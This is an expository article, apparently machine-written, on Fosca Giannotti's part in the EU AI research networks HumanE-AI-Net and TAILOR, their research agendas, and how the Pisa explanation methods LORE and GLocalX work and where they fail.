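# Fosca Giannotti's part in the European AI networks HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR

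## What were HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, and what was Giannotti's role in each?

HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR were two artificial intelligence (AI) research networks that the European Union funded from September 2020. HumanE-AI-Net worked on human-centric AI, which extends what people can do and leaves them in control. TAILOR worked on trustworthy AI, which in EU usage since 2019 means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Each network included more than fifty universities, institutes and companies. Italy's National Research Council (CNR) belonged to both and assigned its share of the work to ISTI, its computer science institute in Pisa. Fosca Giannotti, who studies how to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems, was a director of research at ISTI when the networks began.

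Giannotti came to explanation from data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. KDD Lab's *Giannotti Fosca* lists her specialities as data on people's movements, social networks, and ways of mining data that protect privacy. The KDD Lab is a joint laboratory of ISTI, the University of Pisa and the Scuola Normale Superiore, a university in the same city. According to Scuola Normale Superiore's *Fosca Giannotti*, she has co-led the lab since 1996 and became a professor at the Scuola Normale in 2021. Her main employer therefore changed early in the life of both networks, though she remained an associate researcher at ISTI, according to European Research Council's *Fosca Giannotti*.

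She also leads her own project, "XAI" (grant no. 834756), funded by the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds individual scientists. The grant pays for explainable AI (XAI), methods that make a model's decisions or inner logic understandable to people. The project's summary, on CNR's *XAI*, starts with a story about a wealthy friend who asks a bank for a credit card and gets a very low limit. Nobody at the bank can explain why. After a long search, the friend learns that an algorithm lowered the score because the previous owner of the friend's house had bad credit. The bank's algorithm is a black box, a decision model whose logic its users cannot see or cannot follow.

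KDD Lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* lists the grant's planned term as 30 September 2019 to 30 September 2024. Work continued for another year, since *Periodic Reporting for period 5* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, covers the months up to 30 September 2025. The project had five lines of research: explanation algorithms, languages for expressing explanations, a shared platform for data and code, case studies with users, and ethics and law. It produced about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses. The budget shares on Opendata, web and dolomites, a website that mirrors EU project data, add up to €2.5 million: €1,265,750 for CNR, €1,022,000 for the University of Pisa and €212,250 for the Scuola Normale.

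### How the networks came about

A network of excellence is an EU-funded consortium that links existing research centres around a shared agenda. The partners keep their own staff and programmes, and the EU money pays for joint work such as short projects, research visits, summer schools and doctoral training. In March 2020, Linköping University (2020) announced that the European Commission had selected four networks to strengthen European AI research: HumanE-AI-Net, TAILOR, AI4Media and ELISE. A fifth consortium, VISION, worked alongside them.

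HumanE-AI-Net's forerunner, HumanE AI, was largely a planning project that began on 1 March 2019, eighteen months before the network. According to CORDIS, its deliverables included workshops on a research vision, a framework for ethical AI, and proposals for the organisation and legal form of a large European AI initiative. The project's summary in CNR's *Humane AI* mentions a "Humane AI Flagship" and AI "that extends rather than replaces human intelligence". It also lists "fully explainable machine learning systems" among the research challenges, so explainability was on the agenda before the network started.

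CNR names Giannotti as its project manager for HumanE AI, with ISTI as the responsible institute and three other CNR institutes taking part. The project summary covers the whole project and lists no author, though Giannotti may well have contributed to its line about explainable systems.

### HumanE-AI-Net

Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated HumanE-AI-Net. In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, he compares the AI the network wanted to a "cognitive exoskeleton" that lets people keep doing what they want to do, but with more strength. That goal needed more than computer scientists, so the consortium also recruited specialists in human-computer interaction, social science and law.

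CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants besides the coordinator, including affiliated bodies and a few members that left early. CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, the Polish edition of the article with Lukowicz's comparison, gives the total cost as €12,135,769, of which the EU paid €11,996,875. Split evenly among sixty organisations over four years, the EU's share comes to about €50,000 per organisation per year, roughly the cost of one junior researcher. The real shares were surely uneven, but a budget of this size could connect research groups without doing much to sustain them.

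The network organised its work into microprojects, short projects by a few researchers from different partners. One group built an augmented-reality system that shows surgeons images of a pancreatic tumour and the tissue around it while they operate. Another estimated air pollution from large datasets instead of expensive roadside sensors, and a third worked on chatbots to help migrants with official forms. In 2021 the consortium also ran the Advanced Course on AI, a four-day school with 14 tutorials that 60 students attended in Berlin and another 50 online, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

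Sources disagree about when the network ended. KDD Lab's *HumanE AI Network* lists 31 August 2023, and CORDIS lists 31 August 2024. The 2024 date is more likely to be correct, because CORDIS is the funder's own database and the Portuguese partner INESC TEC gives the same date.

CNR's page *HumanE-AI-Net* lists Giannotti as project manager. DFKI ran the network, so in that role she can only have managed CNR's part of it. That part was not small, with ISTI as the responsible institute and four other institutes collaborating in fields from cognitive science to complex systems. The page still listed Giannotti in December 2025, long after her move to the Scuola Normale, so it is unclear how much of the daily management she did after 2021.

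Internet Festival's *Dino Pedreschi* describes Pedreschi, Giannotti's fellow head of the KDD Lab, as scientific director of the network's research line on "Societal-aware AI". Pisa therefore had a leading place in the network's science, though Pedreschi held the title.

### TAILOR

Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TAILOR ("Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization"). According to CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, its founders held that only a combination of learning, reasoning and optimisation (the search for the best solution under given constraints) could make AI trustworthy. Systems that learn from data have had great success, but their inner workings are hard to follow. Systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge are easier to explain, but that knowledge is hard to write down and even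 harder to acquire, as the University of Freiburg, one of the partners, points out. TAILOR's claim about combining the three is stronger and narrower than any in HumanE-AI-Net's programme.

CORDIS reports that TAILOR had 54 partners from 20 countries and that around 100 more laboratories joined as network members. The fact sheet lists 58 participants besides Linköping, probably because it includes affiliated bodies and former members. The University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* and CNR-ILC's *TAILOR* both date the network from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, while the Jožef Stefan Institute's *TAILOR* puts the end a year earlier. The later date fits the network's own schedule, in which the second version of its handbook was due in month 46, early summer 2024.

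TAILOR divided its work into work packages, the standing divisions of an EU project, rather than using microprojects as HumanE-AI-Net did. Five of these work packages were basic research programmes. TAILOR also had a Connectivity Fund, open to both partners and network members, which paid for joint projects and long research visits. The pandemic hindered this collaboration, and the consortium held no physical project meetings for the first eighteen months. It still produced more than 100 scientific articles in that time, but only "more than 14" had authors from two or more partners. Most of the early output therefore came from partners working alone, and the network's contribution to it is hard to see.

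The most relevant work package is the third, WP3, on trustworthy AI. In CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Francesca Pratesi of CNR lists its six dimensions as explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. The documents don't show Giannotti in charge of explainability, though it is her own subject. CNR's *TAILOR* gives Umberto Straccia of ISTI as the contact. Straccia and Pratesi coordinated WP3's handbook, an encyclopedia of terms in trustworthy AI, according to KInIT's *TAILOR Handbook*. TAILOR's welcome page for the handbook describes WP3 without naming a leader, and the chapter on explainability names no task leader.

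According to a note at the end of TAILOR's *Explainable AI* chapter, Pratesi adapted the text from two earlier works that Giannotti co-wrote: a chapter on ethics with Pratesi and Roberto Trasarti, and a survey of methods for explaining black boxes with Riccardo Guidotti and four others. The TAILOR chapter also takes its classification of the problem from that survey. Giannotti's documented part in TAILOR is therefore as a co-author of earlier work that the network reused. She may have done more, but no document supports a claim that she led WP3 or its explainability task.

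### Whose paper is it?

Several grants often support the same paper, which makes it difficult to credit a publication to one project. CORDIS keeps a publication list for each project, based on what the consortium reports. The author list on the paper shows who signed it. Most papers also end with a funding acknowledgement that includes grant numbers, which are 952026 for HumanE-AI-Net, 952215 for TAILOR and 834756 for the ERC project. The acknowledgement is usually the best guide to funding, because the authors wrote it themselves when they published.

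On the list for HumanE-AI-Net, CORDIS's *HumanE AI Network*, there are about 120 entries, some of them duplicates. Giannotti is an author of exactly two:

- *Ethics of smart cities* (2021), a journal article on designing cities around values, with Dirk Helbing as first author and seven other co-authors, Pedreschi among them.
- *Prediction and Explanation of Privacy Risk on Mobility Data with Neural Networks* (2020), a workshop paper by Francesca Naretto, Roberto Pellungrini, Franco Maria Nardini and Giannotti.

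The second paper is also on CORDIS's list for the ERC project, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, under the same identifier. At least three more papers from the Pisa explanation group are on both lists, though Giannotti did not co-author those. The 2019 forerunner's list also overlaps with the ERC list. Giannotti co-authored three of its eight publications, and one of these, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black Box Decision Making*, is on the ERC list as well. The explanation method in that paper, LORE, goes back to a 2018 manuscript, before either project had started. Adding up the lists would count some papers twice and credit the EU projects with an idea that the group already had.

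The two papers listed for Giannotti over four years are a poor measure of her work in the network. Two is a very small number for the manager of CNR's part, but managing five institutes' share of a consortium does not produce papers. The list is also imprecise. It includes a paper from a 2019 conference, held the year before the network existed, and omits *Mobility Constraints in Segregation Models* (2023), which the KDD Lab credits to the network on its website.

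The ERC project lists more than twenty papers that Giannotti co-authored, including the one on LORE and one on GLocalX, a method that merges explanations of single decisions into an explanation of the whole model. It also lists well-known methods that colleagues in Pisa published without her, such as Doctor XAI, which explains predictions made from patients' health records. The project also had more money per institution, with €2.5 million for three, compared with an average of €200,000 per member in the networks. Most likely, the ERC grant paid for most of the Pisa research on explanation, and the networks gave it partners, an audience and a place in a European programme.

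### After 2024

HumanE-AI-Net's most visible legacy is Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), an annual conference on how people and AI systems can work together, which it launched with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre. The first edition took place in 2022, and the fourth was set for Pisa in June 2025. Lukowicz justified the conference by arguing that scientific communities "are usually defined by the venues where they publish and meet", and that a conference can continue after a grant ends. Giannotti's documented role in the series is as co-author of two papers, one in 2022 on the privacy risks of explanation methods and one in 2024 on whether large language models can explain decision trees. CORDIS does not list the organisers of the Pisa meeting.

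The four networks and VISION also founded a joint doctoral programme, the International AI Doctoral Academy. In Italy, the national research programme FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) includes a part on human-centred AI. A further EU project, the successor to the ERC project, is to turn ILLUME, one of XAI's last explanation tools, into software that people outside the laboratory can use. The first extensions are to include genetic and protein data. The project's CORDIS description does not include an investigator's name.

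## What did the networks' research agendas ask for, and what in them came from Pisa?

HumanE-AI-Net's forerunner, HumanE AI, finished a research plan in November 2019, and TAILOR's members drafted a roadmap in 2022. The two documents share several passages almost word for word. Other lines in the TAILOR draft come from papers that Giannotti wrote with colleagues in Pisa before either network existed.

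### The HumanE AI plan of 2019

*HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019) lists fourteen contributors, including Giannotti and Pedreschi. James Crowley, of the French computer science institute Inria, did most of the writing and editing, using material from workshops in Brussels and The Hague and from a "writing team". The revision history does not link contributors to passages, so the list shows that Giannotti contributed but not what she contributed.

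The plan has five research areas:

- Learning, reasoning and planning with a "human in the loop", so that people can follow what a system is doing and also steer it.
- Perception and modelling of real surroundings, including people's actions, emotions and social situations.
- Interaction and collaboration between people and AI systems, robots among them.
- Societal awareness, meaning the effects that arise when many people and many AI systems influence one another.
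- Legal and ethical foundations, including the right of affected people to contest a decision.

Explanation matters most in the area on the human in the loop. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted a system to report on its progress and take guidance while it worked, as well as explaining its result at the end. A user might object that "this is wrong because…", and the system would learn from both the objection and the reason. It could also pick up feedback from the user's voice, face or behaviour, or ask a question such as "Should we explore this?"

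A system has to represent a reason before it can use it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, while people tend to argue in concepts, causes and rules. The plan therefore called for hybrid representations, which combine learned patterns with stated knowledge, so that a person and a machine can refer to the same thing when they disagree. Stories were one candidate, because they put events in order and connect them by cause and effect, and people already use them to explain things to each other. Crowley and Lukowicz conceded that researchers had no agreed way of building such hybrids.

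Here the plan cites "Guidotti 2019" for a method that audits a model and produces factual and counterfactual rules. A factual rule gives the grounds for a decision, and a counterfactual rule gives what would have to change in the case for the decision to be different. The description fits LORE, the Pisa group's rule-based method, but the bibliography entry is for the group's survey of explanation methods, a different paper by the same six people. Giannotti co-wrote both papers, so the citation error doesn't affect her credit.

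LORE is an odd example for this purpose, though. A few paragraphs earlier, Crowley and Lukowicz had asked for explanations that go beyond "simple links between the input and output spaces". LORE finds just such links by running many slightly different cases through a black box and deriving rules from the outputs. It doesn't examine the model's internal representations, let alone share them with a user. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) presented this as a strength, because a method that ignores a model's internals works on any model. That is a good argument, but for a different research programme. Pisa could offer HumanE AI a working method for explaining finished decisions, but the more ambitious request remained unmet.

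The plan also describes a problem that explaining single decisions cannot solve. A driver can easily understand why a navigation system recommends a detour. But if thousands of drivers get equally sensible recommendations, they may jam the side streets, and no explanation of a single recommendation would reveal this. Crowley and Lukowicz treated such effects as a new set of explainability problems that would persist even if researchers could explain every individual system. Pedreschi later directed HumanE-AI-Net's work on this subject.

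The plan's strictest demand, in the part on ethics and law, is that AI tools that cannot explain their predictions "should simply not be adopted in high-stakes decision making", which includes health, justice and job screening. In support, it cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

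Crowley and Lukowicz framed the question of how much explanation is enough as one of where to draw the boundary between the algorithmic details that a decision-maker can safely ignore and the information that the decision-maker must have. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic model can probably ignore the arithmetic inside it, but needs to know if it relied on a test result that the doctor believes to be wrong. The plan adds that researchers should judge the quality of the final decision as well as the accuracy of the tool. A very accurate model could still lead to poor decisions if people misread its advice.

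### TAILOR's roadmap

The draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* covers 2022 to 2030. The University of Bologna and Inria were its main contributors. They first sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the network's work packages, got too few replies to build a roadmap, and then gathered material at workshops. Three more workshops, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare, brought in 180 people from research, industry and politics. According to CORDIS, HumanE-AI-Net helped organise these, along with VISION and CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers.

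TAILOR intended its roadmap for research funders and politicians as well as scientists. It expected the roadmap to influence the European Commission's investments, as part of a joint effort with HumanE-AI-Net and four other initiatives. In *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022), the network's coordinator, Fredrik Heintz, complains that many of the EU's proposals on AI are written by legal specialists without expert knowledge of the field.

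TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) left detailed priorities and timing to a second version, to which outside initiatives could also contribute. In December 2024, more than three months after the grant ended, the notice for the roadmap on the EU's AI-on-demand platform still described it as a first version and a "living document".

The roadmap's six dimensions of trustworthy AI roughly match six of the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. The one left out, human agency and oversight, was the centre of HumanE-AI-Net's programme. For each dimension, TAILOR wanted methods for checking whether an existing system complies, repairing it if it does not, and designing a new one that does. The editors expected the dimensions to conflict. For instance, anonymising personal data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate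 and its results harder to interpret. Some dimensions are also hard to define. Heintz asks in Törneholm's article whether justice means giving everyone equal resources or giving each person enough to reach the same level.

The roadmap builds on TAILOR's founding thesis that trustworthy AI needs learning, optimisation and reasoning together. The editors blamed part of the distrust of AI on methods that rely only on data, and proposed several ways to combine approaches. One builds rules into a neural network as background knowledge. Another joins a learning system to a solver, a program that searches for the best plan. A delivery company could then train its demand forecasting model to avoid the errors that ruin its schedule, instead of treating all errors alike.

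The thesis is a premise of the roadmap, not a result. The editors left open how to divide knowledge between the learned and rule-based parts, and whether the two should share a representation. They also acknowledged that many existing methods did not scale and that most of the software was academic prototypes.

The section on explainability describes how researchers can either build models that are transparent by design or produce post-hoc explanations for existing black-box models. A post-hoc explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering one decision. The open problems include developing explanation languages that both people and machines can use, combining text with images, measuring how well people understand an explanation, and creating shared benchmarks for comparing methods.

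TAILOR discusses causality separately. Most models learn only correlations, which can mislead people who act on them. For example, a hospital's data may show more deaths among patients on a certain drug only because doctors prescribe it to the sickest. Methods for learning causes from data exist, but according to TAILOR they work poorly with thousands of variables or with hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the supposed cause and its effect.

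Large language models changed the agenda between 2019 and 2022. The HumanE AI plan had called for language research to move away from black boxes and connect neural networks with human-readable databases, but the field built much larger black boxes. TAILOR's editors therefore added a section on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks), which had become more prominent since they planned the network. They called language models "extreme black-box models" and worried about bias, energy use and dependence on companies outside Europe. They also noted that even multilingual models covered at most about 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

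The editors also wrote that language models could not perform even very simple deductions, partly because they lacked a link to formal knowledge. That judgement is out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important open problems in mathematics, which he had produced with the aid of an AI model. The complaint about explanation did not depend on the models being weak, and it probably matters more when a model can reason better than the people who have to check it.

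### What came from Pisa

The footnotes of TAILOR's draft are the best evidence of what came from Pisa. The explainability section cites only two papers, one on GLocalX for global explanations and one on LORE for local ones. Both came from Pisa, and Giannotti co-wrote both. One of the privacy section's three references is a paper by Pratesi, Giannotti and three others on PRIMULE, a method for reducing privacy risks in user profiles. The fairness section cites a paper Pedreschi co-wrote without Giannotti on FairLens, a tool for auditing clinical decision support.

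Several passages in the draft also closely match earlier texts. One of these texts is *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper that develops the 2018 argument.

| Passage in TAILOR's draft | Earlier text with nearly the same words |
|---|---|
| Explanations should be "sound and complete in statistical and causal terms" | Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018, and Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019 |
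| AI should aim at "empowering and engaging people" | Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019 |
| Researchers on explanation need a "common ground" | Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019 |
| What a decision-maker can safely ignore | Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019 |
| Audits to find discrimination and its causes | Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019 |
| Accountability as governance of a system's design and use | Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019 |

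The shared "sound and complete" sentence is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because both versions continue with a list of the people who need explanations, from those subject to a decision to developers, researchers, policymakers and auditors, in the same order. TAILOR's editors made one useful change. The Pisa group wanted explanations that all these people could understand, while the roadmap calls for adapting the level of explanation to each, since a developer looking for a bug and a customer who was refused a loan need different things. Both Pisa papers acknowledge funding from SoBigData, another EU project, so neither network paid for the original idea.

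The origin of the passage on what to ignore is less clear. It is in neither of the Pisa papers, and the HumanE AI plan is the earliest of these documents to contain it. Giannotti or Pedreschi may have written it, since explanation and discrimination were both Pisa subjects, and CNR's membership of both consortia could easily explain how the passage got from one document to the other. But the plan had twelve other contributors, some of them specialists in ethics, and it does not identify who wrote the passage.

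TAILOR's explainability section is also somewhat weaker than the earlier text. It keeps the boundary between what to know and what to ignore, but leaves out the call to keep unexplained tools away from high-stakes decisions. It recommends only that "some logical and rational hints" should support the statistics when people rely on statistical validation.

Pisa's contribution is explicit in TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, where Pratesi adapted the entry on explainability from Giannotti's earlier work. The entry uses the Pisa survey's classification, which separates building a transparent model from explaining an existing black box. Explaining a black box can mean describing the whole model, giving the reasons for one outcome, or inspecting how the model's behaviour changes with its input.

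TAILOR's entry repeats two warning examples from the 2018 Pisa paper. One is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending and that wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The other is an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Pedreschi and colleagues had attributed the snow to an accident in the data. The handbook corrects this, explaining that the researchers who trained the classifier had chosen its 20 training photos deliberately for an experiment.

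Other parts of the entry come from elsewhere, such as its summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that explanations should be meaningful to their audience and accurate about the system. These aims can conflict, because a layperson may find a full account useless, and a shorter one may leave out much of what the system did. The entry also dates the origin of explainable AI to the GDPR, which is too late, since the 2018 Pisa paper cites work from 1995 on extracting rules from neural networks.

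Giannotti also contributed to HumanE-AI-Net's teaching. She, Francesca Naretto and Francesco Bodria wrote "Explainable for Trustworthy AI", a chapter from the Advanced Course on AI that the network ran in 2021.

### Which goals had a measure of success?

Crowley and Lukowicz proposed a sensible way to make goals testable. For each ability they wanted AI to have, researchers would publish test data and performance indicators, then try competing approaches. The plan does not apply this method to explanation. Its part on explanation raises questions, such as whether explanatory AI has a general structure, without specifying what would count as an answer.

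A system's estimates of its own uncertainty are much easier to test. About 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. The HumanE AI plan called for extending guarantees of this kind to systems made of several models, and TAILOR's safety section includes the question of how often and how badly a system may fail. The roadmap's goals for reproducibility can also be checked, at least in their simplest form, which is that another team with the same data and tools should get the same results.

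Microprojects had a weaker test. Each had to produce something tangible, such as a publication, a dataset or a demonstrator. This guarded against projects that produced nothing, but a microproject could pass without advancing any of the plan's larger aims.

TAILOR names six possible measures of how comprehensible an explanation is (fidelity, stability, minimality, plausibility, faithfulness and actionability) but sets no target for any of them. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a black box, gives the same answer as the black box. It does not measure comprehension, because a surrogate with hundreds of rules could score very well and still be unreadable. The editors wanted the measures to draw on research in human-computer interaction and cognitive science, which would help, but they left that work for later.

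Some of the roadmap's main objectives were so general that almost any activity would have served them. One was to provide guidelines for strengthening and enlarging the network of research centres, and another was to identify directions for collaboration with industry and government.

The Pisa papers were more exact than the agendas that borrowed from them. In 2018, Pedreschi and colleagues listed four requirements for an explanation method: it should work on any model, express its results in logic, explain both single cases and the whole model, and imitate the black box closely. They proposed scoring explanations on fidelity and simplicity together. In a first trial on the COMPAS data, they reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. The result was preliminary and came from only one dataset, but other groups could test it by repeating the trial.

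TAILOR's explainability section has no such combined score. Its most recognisable borrowing from Pisa is the line about soundness and completeness. The Pisa group had no test for the causal half of that line either. In 2019 Pedreschi and colleagues wrote that, with a few exceptions, nobody had yet used causal inference to explain machine-learning models.

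## How do the explanation methods from Pisa work, and where do they fail?

The methods follow a plan that Pedreschi and colleagues published in 2018. It covers two tasks, building a model together with its explanation and explaining a black box that somebody else built, usually without access to its training data or internals. The second task is harder, especially if outsiders cannot submit test cases or don't know which information the model uses.

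The classification in TAILOR's handbook comes from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), in which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues wrote that an explanation has to imitate the decision-maker accurately and make sense to people. Researchers mostly judged how understandable an explanation was by its size, such as the number of rules. None of the work in the survey had measured how long people took to understand an explanation.

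The plan's four requirements (work on any model, use logic, explain single cases and the whole model, imitate closely) are hard to meet together. Rules for a whole model tend to be crude if there are few of them and unreadable if there are many. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a way around this that rests on three assumptions:

- Explanations should be logical rules, because logic is close to the language of reasoning.
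- A black box may be very complicated overall, but the boundary between its decisions is probably simple near any single case.
- Similar cases have similar explanations, which a program can merge.

They therefore took a "local-first" approach, which explains single decisions and then merges the results. They defended the second assumption by pointing out that a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned the quirks of its training data. This is a fair argument for developers who have already checked their model, but it is less useful to auditors, who may be examining a model because they suspect it is bad.

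### How LORE explains one decision

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE for the local step. The method must be able to query the black box as often as necessary. It works as follows:

1. Generate about 1,000 artificial cases close to the real one, using the black box's answers to get half with the same decision and half with the opposite decision.
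2. Train a small decision tree on these cases and the black box's answers.
3. Follow the real case down the tree and read off the rule that applies to it.
4. Find the branches with the opposite decision that require the fewest changes. These are the counterfactuals.

A genetic algorithm does the first step. It starts with copies of the real case, swaps values between them, replaces some values at random, keeps the cases with the best scores and repeats this for ten generations. For the half with the opposite decision, the score is:

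fitness(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

In this formula, x is the real case, z is an artificial one, b is the black box's decision, and d is the distance between the cases, from 0 to 1. I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the other half, the first term becomes I[b(z) = b(x)]. The best scores therefore go to cases that get the required decision and are very similar, but not identical, to the real one. LIME, an older method, samples the neighbourhood at random, so it can easily miss the boundary where the decision changes.

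### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a person with a monthly income of €1,800 and a temporary contract asks a bank for €12,000, and the bank's model refuses. LORE generates an artificial applicant who asks for only €7,500, at a distance of 0.1 from the real applicant, and the model accepts. This case scores 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 for the opposite-decision half. A case at the same distance that the model refuses scores 0.9, and an exact copy of the real applicant scores 0.

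After ten generations, LORE trains a tree with four branches:

- Loan up to €8,000: grant.
- Loan above €8,000 and income up to €2,000: refuse.
- Loan above €8,000, income above €2,000 and permanent contract: grant.
- Loan above €8,000, income above €2,000 and temporary contract: refuse.

The applicant is on the second branch, so the explanation is that the loan is above €8,000 and the income is no more than €2,000. The applicant could reach the first branch by changing only the loan, while the third would take both a higher income and a permanent contract. LORE suggests the option with the fewest changes, a loan of €8,000 or less. It doesn't account for how difficult a change is, so giving up a third of the loan counts the same as earning one euro more.

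### How well does the tree match the black box?

The tree is only a surrogate for the bank's model. As a formula, its fidelity is:

fidelity = (number of cases in Z with c(z) = b(z)) / (number of cases in Z)

where c is the tree's decision and Z is the set of cases used for the comparison. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about incomes, reoffending and credit, with three types of black box, and reported an average fidelity of 0.993. They used the F1 score, a related measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, instead of the simple share. More importantly, they measured it on the same artificial cases that they had used to train the tree, which flatters the result.

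On the real cases, the tree's prediction matched the black box's decision about 96% of the time, so roughly one explanation in 25 was for a decision the black box had not made. When the researchers changed a case to match a counterfactual from the tree and submitted it to the black box, the decision changed only about 59% of the time. At that rate, four in ten applicants who followed LORE's advice would be refused again. The four other ways of generating neighbours that the researchers tried reached 50% at best. Counterfactual cases lie just across the tree's boundary, so even a slightly misplaced threshold can make the advice wrong.

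### Unstable explanations and useless advice

LORE may also give different reasons for the same decision if it is run again, because each run randomly generates different neighbours. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times per case and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a neural network trained on German credit data, the average overlap was 0.69. Anchor, a rival method by LIME's developers, scored 0.53.

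Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, addressed this by generating five neighbourhoods, training a tree on each and merging the trees into one. They reported a large improvement in stability. The new version also starts again if the merged tree and the black box give different decisions for the real case. It runs each counterfactual case through the black box and leaves the case out if the decision doesn't change. This fixes much of the problem with the 2018 version, but the explanation can still include the counterfactual rule behind an omitted case.

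One of their measures of instability compares a case x with its five nearest neighbours x′ in the data:

instability(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The explanation e is a list with a one for each feature it mentions and a zero for each feature it doesn't. The measure is high if very similar people get explanations with different features. But it ignores thresholds, so a rule about incomes below €2,000 and one about incomes below €3,000 count as the same explanation, even though only the second applies to someone who earns €2,500.

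"Actionable" in the title means that a person can act on the counterfactuals. Users can now specify which features cannot change, or can change in only one direction. If the applicant in the invented example needs the full €12,000, LORE drops the suggestion to borrow less and recommends a higher income and a permanent contract. This advice is more relevant but requires two changes instead of one.

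The right constraints depend on who the explanation is for. In an example from the COMPAS data on reoffending, LORE found that the model would have given a black defendant a lower risk score if the defendant had been white. The defendant cannot act on this, but a judge checking the model for bias needs to know it.

All these explanations rely on people being able to follow elementary logic. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that psychologists question whether formal logic describes how people reason, even with simple if-then rules.

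### How GLocalX merges the rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues developed the second step of the local-first plan in *GLocalX* (2021). The published paper acknowledges both networks and the ERC grant, but the team submitted it in February 2020, six months before the networks started, so the networks can only have supported the revisions.

GLocalX starts with one LORE rule per case. It finds the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of people and tries to merge them. When overlapping rules give the same decision, it joins them into a broader rule. In an invented example, one rule might refuse loans above €8,000 to people who earn up to €2,000, and another might refuse loans above €10,000 to people who earn up to €2,300. The joint rule refuses loans above €8,000 to people who earn up to €2,300. Merging can reduce fidelity because the joint rule also applies to people whom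 neither original rule covered, such as someone who earns €2,200 and wants to borrow €9,000.

When the rules disagree, GLocalX keeps the one that imitates the black box better and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. It accepts a merge only if a combined score for fidelity and simplicity does not get worse. At the end, it discards the weakest rules.

Setzu and colleagues tested the method on US census data about income (Adult), COMPAS, German credit data and Diva, a private dataset on tax fraud from the Italian finance ministry. The only black box they used on all four was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table compares the method with three models that learned directly from the forest's decisions: the rule learner CPAR, a full decision tree, and a tree pruned to four levels.

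| Dataset | GLocalX | CPAR | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.902 (10 rules) | 0.944 (107) | 0.959 (926) | 0.935 (26) |
| COMPAS | 0.870 (6 rules) | 0.908 (53) | 0.906 (452) | 0.886 (30) |
| German credit | 0.786 (2 rules) | 0.773 (18) | 0.830 (76) | 0.796 (28) |
| Diva | 0.854 (26 rules) | 0.850 (221) | 0.853 (976) | 0.836 (28) |

GLocalX used the fewest rules every time, partly because Setzu and colleagues set the number it kept to be lower than the smallest rival's. The pruned tree skips the local step, yet it had higher fidelity than GLocalX on three of the four datasets with no more than 30 rules. These results don't show that starting from local explanations is the better way to get a global one when the data are available.

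The case for GLocalX is stronger when the data are unavailable. A version that had only the local rules and an estimate of how the features were distributed lost at most about three percentage points of fidelity. Merging the rules also clearly helps, since pooling all 1,515 local rules for the COMPAS forest without merging them gave a fidelity of only 0.658.

The labels on the six COMPAS rules that Setzu and colleagues print are almost certainly swapped. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences and a light charge will not reoffend, and another predicts that people with fewer than two prior offences and little time in prison will reoffend. Yet according to a table in the same paper, people in the "reoffending" group had 9.89 prior offences on average, compared with 2.75 in the other group. The six rules are short enough to check, but this error would be much harder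 to notice in a list of 1,515 rules.

Readable rules can still hide an unequal effect. Setzu and colleagues found no obvious racial bias in the wording of the six rules. They had to count the people to whom the rules applied to find that 70% of the "reoffending" group were African-American, compared with 50% of the other group.

### Movement data and images

Rules work best on tables with named columns. Two papers that CORDIS lists for HumanE-AI-Net deal with other kinds of data. Naretto, Pellungrini, Nardini and Giannotti used neural networks to predict the privacy risk in records of people's movements, and explained the predictions. Carlo Metta, Guidotti and three others, without Giannotti, explained how a classifier labels images of skin lesions. A rule about pixel values would mean nothing to a doctor, so they used examples of similar images, some that get the same label and some that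 get a different one.

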